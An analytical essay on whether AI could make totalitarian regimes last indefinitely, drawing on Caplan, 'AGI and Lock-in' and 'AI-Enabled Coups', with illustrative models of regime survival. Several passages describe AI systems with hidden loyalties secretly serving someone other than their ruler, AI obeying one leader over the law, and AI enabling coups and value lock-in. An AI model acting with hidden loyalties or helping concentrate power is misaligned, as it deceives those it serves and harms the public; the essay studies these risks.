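Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. In extracts from his chapter published on Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet Union and China both relaxed their rule after Stalin and Mao died. He thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. A regime can close the country to bring up successors who believe in the system, but the country then falls behind richer rivals. If it opens up to keep pace, its future leaders see how people live elsewhere and lose faith.

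Bad policies play a smaller part in Caplan's account. Econlib's *The Idea Trap* argues that socialist governments rarely abandoned failed policies and often reacted to failure with more radical ones. It adds that living standards in the Soviet bloc had never been better when Gorbachev's reforms began, and that there was no reason the Soviet empire couldn't have survived. On this view, rulers' economic errors mattered mostly because there were freer countries to compare with. Caplan therefore regards world government as the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession as the main technological one. In an Econlib (2008) extract, he estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, though he admits that this involves guesswork.

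Franco's experience supports Caplan on succession. He filled Spain's institutions with hardliners and believed he had left everything "well tied", but the successors he had chosen or tolerated dismantled the dictatorship. An AI might solve this problem for a ruler. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024), published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that a regime could encode its ideology and objectives in an AI system that outlives the regime's founders. But the article puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1%, using a calculation it calls highly simplified.

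Some evidence also suggests that ageing matters less than Caplan thinks. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which indicates that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. The gain is small because most dictators lose power in other ways first, so Caplan's point about succession would matter more if AI protected rulers from those other threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler has a 10% chance of overthrow and a 3% chance of natural death each year. He would rule for about 8 years on average, and immortality would raise that to 10. If AI cut the risk of overthrow to 1%, he would rule for about 25 years, and immortality would raise that to 100.

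Finnveden and colleagues go further than Caplan. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues a fixed set of values, whether democratic or tyrannical, for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

They examine what has ended governments in the past. Some rebellions succeeded because essential supporters, such as soldiers, joined them or failed to stop them. An institution run by loyal AI systems would not depend on such people. Other rebellions succeeded even though the government's supporters opposed them, and a government with a large enough advantage in power could prevent those. Foreign intervention would end if one institution dominated the world, and AI systems would not age as human rulers do.

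Finnveden and his co-authors claim that this is possible, but not that it is likely. It depends on conditions that nobody has met. Engineers would have to learn how to reliably give AI systems the intended values, and the institution would need uncontested military and economic power. But the institution wouldn't have to be stable from the start, since a ruler could secure a few decades in power and use them to make his position safer.

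Finnveden and his co-authors deal less fully with mistakes. They show that an institution could store its values in many places, correct random errors and settle disagreements by majority vote. These methods work when different copies make different errors, but if every copy holds the same false belief about the world, they will all vote for the wrong answer. As an extreme option, they mention that an institution could forbid its AI systems to consider questions that might change their values. Such a ban might also block the reasoning that would reveal a practical mistake. They reply in part that a regime willing to give up growth and technical progress could last a long time on Earth, and a regime without rivals can survive many errors.

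In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how someone might gain such power in the first place. They worry about AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, systems with hidden loyalties, and sole access to the most powerful AI by a small group. *Here Are The Pathways* lists AI-enabled coups among the neglected routes to stable authoritarianism.

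A leader who seizes power this way needs fewer human supporters, so his incompetence is less likely to drive away people he depends on. But hidden loyalties in an AI also threaten a ruler already in power. A dictator who bought his AI from a foreign company, or let one ambitious engineer train it, might discover during a coup that it had served someone else from the beginning, even if it couldn't be bribed.

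### How long an error-prone regime would last

The **catastrophe rate** is the yearly chance that a regime brings a catastrophe on itself. If this is *c*, and *f* is the fall rate, meaning the chance that such a catastrophe ends the regime, then the chance that the regime survives *n* years is

(1 − *cf*)ⁿ.

Nobody has measured either rate well, so the numbers in the table only illustrate how they interact.

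| | Catastrophe rate | Fall rate | Yearly chance of collapse | Years until the odds of collapse are even | Average number of catastrophes, including the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 46 | 3.3 |
| Better advice | 2.5% | 30% | 0.75% | 92 | 3.3 |
| Better protection | 5% | 3% | 0.15% | 460 | 33 |
| Better protection, worse judgement | 10% | 3% | 0.3% | 230 | 33 |

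Advice that makes catastrophes half as frequent doubles the life of the regime, so the ruler's subjects suffer the same number of famines and lost wars before it falls, spread over twice as many years. If machines instead make each catastrophe a tenth as dangerous to the ruler, the regime lasts ten times as long and his subjects suffer ten times as many catastrophes. In the last row, the ruler has become careless because he is safe, and his regime still lasts five times as long as it did at the start.

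A regime with a 5% chance of catastrophe each year would have even odds of lasting a thousand years, as in Caplan's forecast, if each catastrophe had about a 1.4% chance of bringing it down. If that chance stayed at 30%, catastrophes would have to come more than 400 years apart on average, which good advice alone seems unlikely to achieve.

These figures exclude every other way a regime can end. The median autocratic regime has lasted fourteen years, far less than 46. Suppose that self-inflicted catastrophes account for a 1.5% yearly chance of collapse and other causes account for the rest of the risk. Cutting the fall rate from 30% to 3% would then lengthen the median regime's life from fourteen years to about nineteen. The large numbers in the table would become relevant only if AI also protected rulers from ordinary coups and elections, which machines that replaced soldiers might do.

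The calculation also assumes that the two rates stay constant, but they may not. Egorov and Sonin expect advice to get worse the longer a dictator rules. If the catastrophe rate started at 5% and rose by one percentage point every five years, the regime would reach even odds of collapse after about 29 years instead of 46. An AI that prevented this decline would delay that point by about 17 years, even if it didn't improve on the advice he had at the start.

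The average risk of collapse can also appear to fall with age because some regimes are more fragile than others. If half of all regimes have a 3% yearly chance of collapse and the other half 0.3%, the average is 1.65% at first. After fifty years, most of the fragile regimes have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.85%. A regime's long survival is therefore weak evidence that its ruler has learned from his mistakes.

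Catastrophes are also not independent of one another. A lost war can empty the treasury and make a famine more likely, or it can give the ruler an excuse to purge the people who might have removed him after the next disaster. The two rates affect each other too, because a ruler who knows that no mistake can unseat him has less reason to test his adviser for flattery.

A regime that faces a constant risk of collapse, however small, is certain to collapse eventually. If the risk keeps shrinking, the regime might never collapse. The risk could shrink this way for the ruler in *AGI and Lock-in* who uses each safe decade to make the next one safer. If his yearly chance of collapse began at 1.5% and halved every twenty years, the regime would have about a 65% chance of never collapsing.
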